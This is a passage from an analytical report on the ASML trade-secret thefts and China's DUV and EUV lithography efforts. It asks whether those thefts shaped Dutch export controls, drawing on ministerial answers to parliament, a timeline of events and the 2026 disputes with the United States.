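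China's DUV programme seems to depend on foreign parts too. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, summarised a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from Zeiss, the German optics company. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably came from ASML equipment or through a reseller. A buyer can use such a lens immediately, but would still have to work out how to make one from a drawing. However, a programme that relies on salvaged lenses can build only as many machines as it has lenses for.

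The main weakness in Wennink's comparison is that files, engineers and parts are more useful together than separately. A lone thief with a few drawings may have no idea where they fit. But Huawei, according to Reuters, coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, some of them from ASML. People who have worked on the machine can tell which drawings matter, and a salvaged part can provide details that a drawing leaves out. If the man did take his files to Huawei, it may be one of the few places outside ASML where someone could use them. How much they helped would still depend on which files he took.

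### How close China is to a working machine

Reuters reported that the Chinese government wants the EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, and that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had not produced any chips.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made and would be on the market within three to five years. The light source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Jo (2026) wrote in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that this was far below what commercial production requires, and that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist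 at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China might be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. That explanation fits Langdao Silex's presentation better than the Shenzhen project, which China tried to keep secret.

These forecasts are compatible, because a prototype could produce a few working chips in 2030 and still be years from reliable production. China's experience with DUV suggests how long it can take to get from one to the other. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines only in 2026. These machines print through a thin layer of water to get finer lines, and ASML and its competitors had them in the late 2000s. Chinese suppliers plan to deliver five this year, while James put ASML's output at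 130.

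## Did the thefts shape Dutch export controls?

No public evidence shows that either theft led the Dutch government to restrict exports. American pressure and the military uses of advanced chips explain the controls much better. The government had also agreed to the second round of controls before ASML reported the 2023 theft. The thefts may have added to Dutch distrust of China, but when ministers answered questions about them, they mostly pointed to policies other than export controls.

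Journalists often cover the thefts and the controls in the same article, which may be why people link them. Gore-Langton, for instance, described the history of the controls and then mentioned the XTAL verdict, but did not claim that one had led to the other.

### The order of events

| Date | The thefts | The controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Engineers copy ASML's OPC software for XTAL | |
| 2019 | The Dutch press reports the XTAL theft in April | The Netherlands begins to withhold the licence for EUV sales to China |
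| 18 December 2020 | | The cabinet adopts a framework for exports of chip technology |
| 7 October 2022 | | The United States restricts its own exports of chip technology to China |
| Late January 2023 | | The Netherlands, the United States and Japan reach an agreement |
| 3 February 2023 | ASML informs the Dutch foreign ministry of the second theft in confidence | |
| 15 February 2023 | ASML discloses the second theft | |
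| 8 March 2023 | | The government announces controls on advanced DUV machines |
| September 2023 | | The DUV controls start |

The Dutch government has withheld the EUV licence since 2019, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a paper from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Gore-Langton attributes the block to pressure from the first Trump administration. Refusing to sell China an EUV machine would not have protected the software that XTAL took, which ASML sold separately. A connection looks plausible because Dutch newspapers reported on XTAL in the same year that the block began.

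The date of the 2023 agreement comes from press reports, and the three governments did not publish its terms. Talks were under way before then. On 12 December 2022, Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to restrict exports. Eight days later, the trade and foreign ministers told parliament that no change of policy was then under consideration and that talks with partner countries were confidential (Schreinemacher and Hoekstra, 2022, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*).

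ASML's notice of 3 February came days after the agreement and months after the talks began, so it is very unlikely to have been the reason for the controls. It could still have affected their details, because the government did not announce them until 33 days later. The XTAL theft is harder to rule out by dates alone, since the government had known about it for almost four years.

The Netherlands tightened its policy once more in late 2023, when it partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China.

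### What ministers told parliament

In 2019 the Christian Democratic MPs Van den Berg and Amhaouch asked whether the XTAL theft could affect national security. Wiebes (2019) replied in *Vragen van de leden Van den Berg en Amhaouch* that the software theft in itself had no direct consequences for national security. The words "in itself" leave open whether the theft mattered as part of something larger. The MPs also asked whether the cabinet was taking the theft into account in its new China strategy. Wiebes answered only that the cabinet had published the strategy on 15 May.

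Amhaouch raised the subject again on 8 June 2021, during question time (*Vragenuur*) in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, after ASML had warned that Dongfang might be exploiting its secrets in China. He said that two Chinese state companies held shares in Dongfang and that it would be naive to expect China to solve the problem. Stef Blok, by then the economy minister, answered that only ASML, as the injured party, could bring a case in China. He said that the government would help if ASML asked, and that he had raised intellectual property with the Chinese government several times.

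Neither the MP nor the minister mentioned export controls, although the Netherlands had been blocking EUV sales for about two years. An MP who wanted a firmer response to the theft might have called for more controls, and a minister defending the government's record might have cited the existing ones. They evidently treated the theft as an intellectual property issue.

Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister, gave the most direct answer after the second theft. Van der Lee, a GreenLeft MP who had also requested the government's 2019 letter on XTAL, asked how the incident affected the agreements on chip exports to China. In *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee*, Schreinemacher (2023) replied on 13 April that the government had taken its measures in view of technological developments and the geopolitical context, and that in the cabinet's opinion the incident had no further effect on chip exports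 to China. The Dutch word for "further", *verder*, often just means "otherwise", so her wording does not show that she was admitting an earlier effect.

Schreinemacher gave no reasoning for this conclusion. She would not discuss what the employee took, how serious the theft was or whether he had ties to the Chinese authorities, because the cabinet does not comment on individual cases. She also had a diplomatic reason to keep the controls separate from an accusation of theft. Dutch policy in principle applies equally to all countries, and a measure that looked like punishment for a Chinese theft would have been harder to defend. Even so, her answer is consistent with the dates.

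### The reasons the government gave

Schreinemacher had set out the official reasons on 1 December 2022, two months before ASML's notice. Her letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), lists three strategic goals for controls on chip technology:

- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies
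- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards

Officials weigh each licence application against these goals, considering what the product can do, who will use it and where it is going. The cabinet adopted the framework containing these goals in December 2020, more than two years before the DUV announcement.

The same letter explains that the American measures of October 2022 largely stopped American companies from exporting very advanced chips and related technology to China. The United States also expected its citizens and residents to stop working on advanced chip production there, which affected Dutch companies with American subsidiaries or staff. Schreinemacher would not disclose what other governments had asked for in talks with the Netherlands.

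In the letter of 8 March 2023, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher justified the new controls by citing the importance of chips for future military and civilian uses and the Dutch position in the supply chain. The controls would cover the most advanced immersion DUV machines and equipment for deposition, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. Dutch companies had a unique and leading position in these technologies, which are crucial for making advanced chips when combined with equipment from other countries. She added that talks with international partners had also shown the need for controls.

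The government would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common export controls by consensus. But Russia is a member and could block new controls. The Netherlands therefore drew up its own export control list, which EU law allows on grounds of public security.

Schreinemacher did not mention theft as a reason in either letter. The omission from the March letter is more telling, because by then she knew about the second theft and ASML had made it public. But the December letter had a confidential annex, and officials briefed MPs behind closed doors on 8 December and 8 March. The thefts may have come up in the annex or the briefings.

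The official reasons have changed little since. In June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a later trade minister who had asked some of the December 2022 questions as an MP, answered questions about a proposed American law. He did not mention the thefts either. Sjoerdsma (2026) described the Dutch approach as "surgical" and based on national security risks, aimed at preventing proliferation and unwanted end use.

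### The case for an indirect influence

The thefts could have influenced the controls through the intelligence services. Van den Berg and Amhaouch argued in 2019 that the XTAL case was part of a pattern of growing Chinese influence, and the AIVD and MIVD already considered China the largest threat in economic espionage. According to Schreinemacher's December 2022 letter, officials use reports from both services to judge the risk of an export. She also described export control as one way to prevent unwanted technology transfer. A theft could therefore make the services more suspicious of China, and their reports could then make officials less willing to grant a licence.

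Theft is also somewhat relevant to the goal of technological leadership, because a country can lose its lead if a rival steals its technology or buys its machines.

This route is plausible, but the two ASML cases were probably a small part of what the services knew, and the services would very likely have reached the same view of China without them. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a July report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes how a Chinese hacking group stole chip designs from NXP between 2017 and 2020. The services also warned that foreign states obtain technology through academic cooperation, investments and acquisitions, in a threat assessment summarised in Ad Valvas' *Foreign powers are after Dutch technology*. The MIVD reported in April 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch chip, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed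 forces, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese spies targeted Dutch industries, including chipmaker ASML, to strengthen military*. The MIVD's report came seven months after the DUV controls started, though ministers may have seen the underlying intelligence earlier.

No Dutch or American official appears to have cited either theft in public when arguing for the controls. American officials argued mainly for keeping a technological lead. According to EUISS, President Biden's national security adviser wanted "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies and cited a strategic environment that had changed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Chinese military exercises around Taiwan.

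### Policies aimed at theft

Theft was more clearly connected to Dutch policy on information security than to export controls. Wiebes told parliament that companies were primarily responsible for protecting their own secrets, while the government shared information about threats and gave security advice. Dutch companies could also rely on a trade secrets act that took effect in October 2018, a month before the XTAL verdict.

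Wiebes and Blok also mentioned a law on investment screening, which lets the government review takeovers that could endanger national security. The law covers providers of vital services and companies with sensitive technology, according to the explanatory memorandum in the Tweede Kamer's *Wet veiligheidstoets investeringen, fusies en overnames*. It took effect in 2023. The XTAL case is unlikely to have inspired the law, because the government included the plan in a letter on threats from foreign states only a week after Het Financieele Dagblad broke the story. The law would not have prevented either theft, because neither required buying a stake in ASML.

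The wider espionage law is more relevant. In 2019 economic espionage was not a separate offence in the Netherlands, Wiebes explained, and prosecutors had to rely on other offences such as hacking. Parliament changed this with an act of 21 March 2025, which took effect on 15 May 2025 (Staatsblad, *Besluit van 8 april 2025 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding*, 2025). The government chose that date, outside the usual schedule for new laws, partly because of the NATO summit in The Hague that June. The act makes it a crime to leak sensitive information to a foreign government when this could seriously harm Dutch interests, even if the information is not a state secret. Security Management's *Vanaf 15 mei meer vormen van spionage strafbaar* gives the example of sensitive company information that another country could misuse.

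This law did not start with ASML either. The committee report of 24 February 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Uitbreiding strafbaarheid spionageactiviteiten* (2023), traces the bill to the coalition agreement of December 2021. Schreinemacher mentioned the bill when MPs asked about the second theft, but wrote that there was too little information to tell whether it would cover such a case.

One difficulty would have been proving a link to a foreign state, because the bill required a prosecutor to show that the suspect was covertly involved with a foreign power. MPs of the liberal party VVD asked whether that could include companies that the state does not evidently control but that must by law help its intelligence services, as in China. The answer would matter a great deal for an engineer who took files to a private Chinese company. In the 2024 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Uitbreiding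 strafbaarheid spionageactiviteiten*, an MP said the minister of justice expected only two or three cases a year under the law.

### Whether controls encourage theft

Export controls on machines do not stop an employee from copying files. They may even make theft more attractive, because a chipmaker that cannot buy an EUV machine has more to gain from learning how to build one. Girardi and Horan consider ASML a highly likely target for this reason, since China's own chip production lacks EUV. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* reports that industry experts concede China's EUV project is moving faster than they expected.

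The objection is probably right that export controls give Chinese firms a reason to steal, but that reason existed before the controls. XTAL's engineers copied ASML's software about four years before the Netherlands blocked EUV sales, and they wanted it for a product they could sell. Unrestricted sales would also have given Chinese engineers more machines to take apart.

The government introduced the controls to limit military use of the technology, not to stop theft. A long delay helps with that even if some technology leaks. China's own EUV machine is still only a prototype, but Chinese chipmakers could have had working ones years ago if ASML had been free to sell to them. The 2023 Dutch control list can also cover software and technical data, so some thefts breach export law too, but this does little to deter an employee who plans to stay in China.

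### The disputes of 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, or any component specially designed for one, and that a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that ASML also said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. Senior American officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not provide evidence. Their accusation concerns banned exports of equipment, not stolen know-how.

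Sjoerdsma first responded on 19 June by calling the Dutch controls "ontzettend robuust" (extremely robust), according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). In his formal answer of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (2026), he wrote that the authorities act when they find grounds for enforcement, and that there were none at present. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence. He agreed with Hoogeveen, an MP of the right-wing party JA21, that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch controls. His answer was more cautious than ASML's denial, because he did not say that there was no EUV machine in China.

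The United States has kept up its pressure with the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions on their exports. Officials would have to refuse licences for China by default, whereas the Netherlands judges each application separately. The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines that Chinese customers already own. American lawmakers hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress is expected to consider in December. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Dutch government knows about both thefts and still opposes these further restrictions, which is evidence against the idea that theft drives its export policy.

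Girardi and Horan use the thefts to argue for policy changes, but mainly for measures other than export controls. They wrote their report for the China Knowledge Network, which the Dutch foreign ministry funds, and they rate the risk of Chinese interference in the chip sector as very high. They present XTAL as an example of Beijing using employees to steal, which goes further than Wiebes's finding of no direct state involvement. They reason that the line between private citizens and the Chinese state is often blurred, but that does not establish what happened at XTAL. Their policy argument is stronger. They call export controls and investment screening necessary but insufficient, because neither covers the knowledge people take with them when they change jobs. They recommend stricter vetting for key technical and managerial roles, stronger protection against insiders, and checks on high-risk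 investments after government approval.
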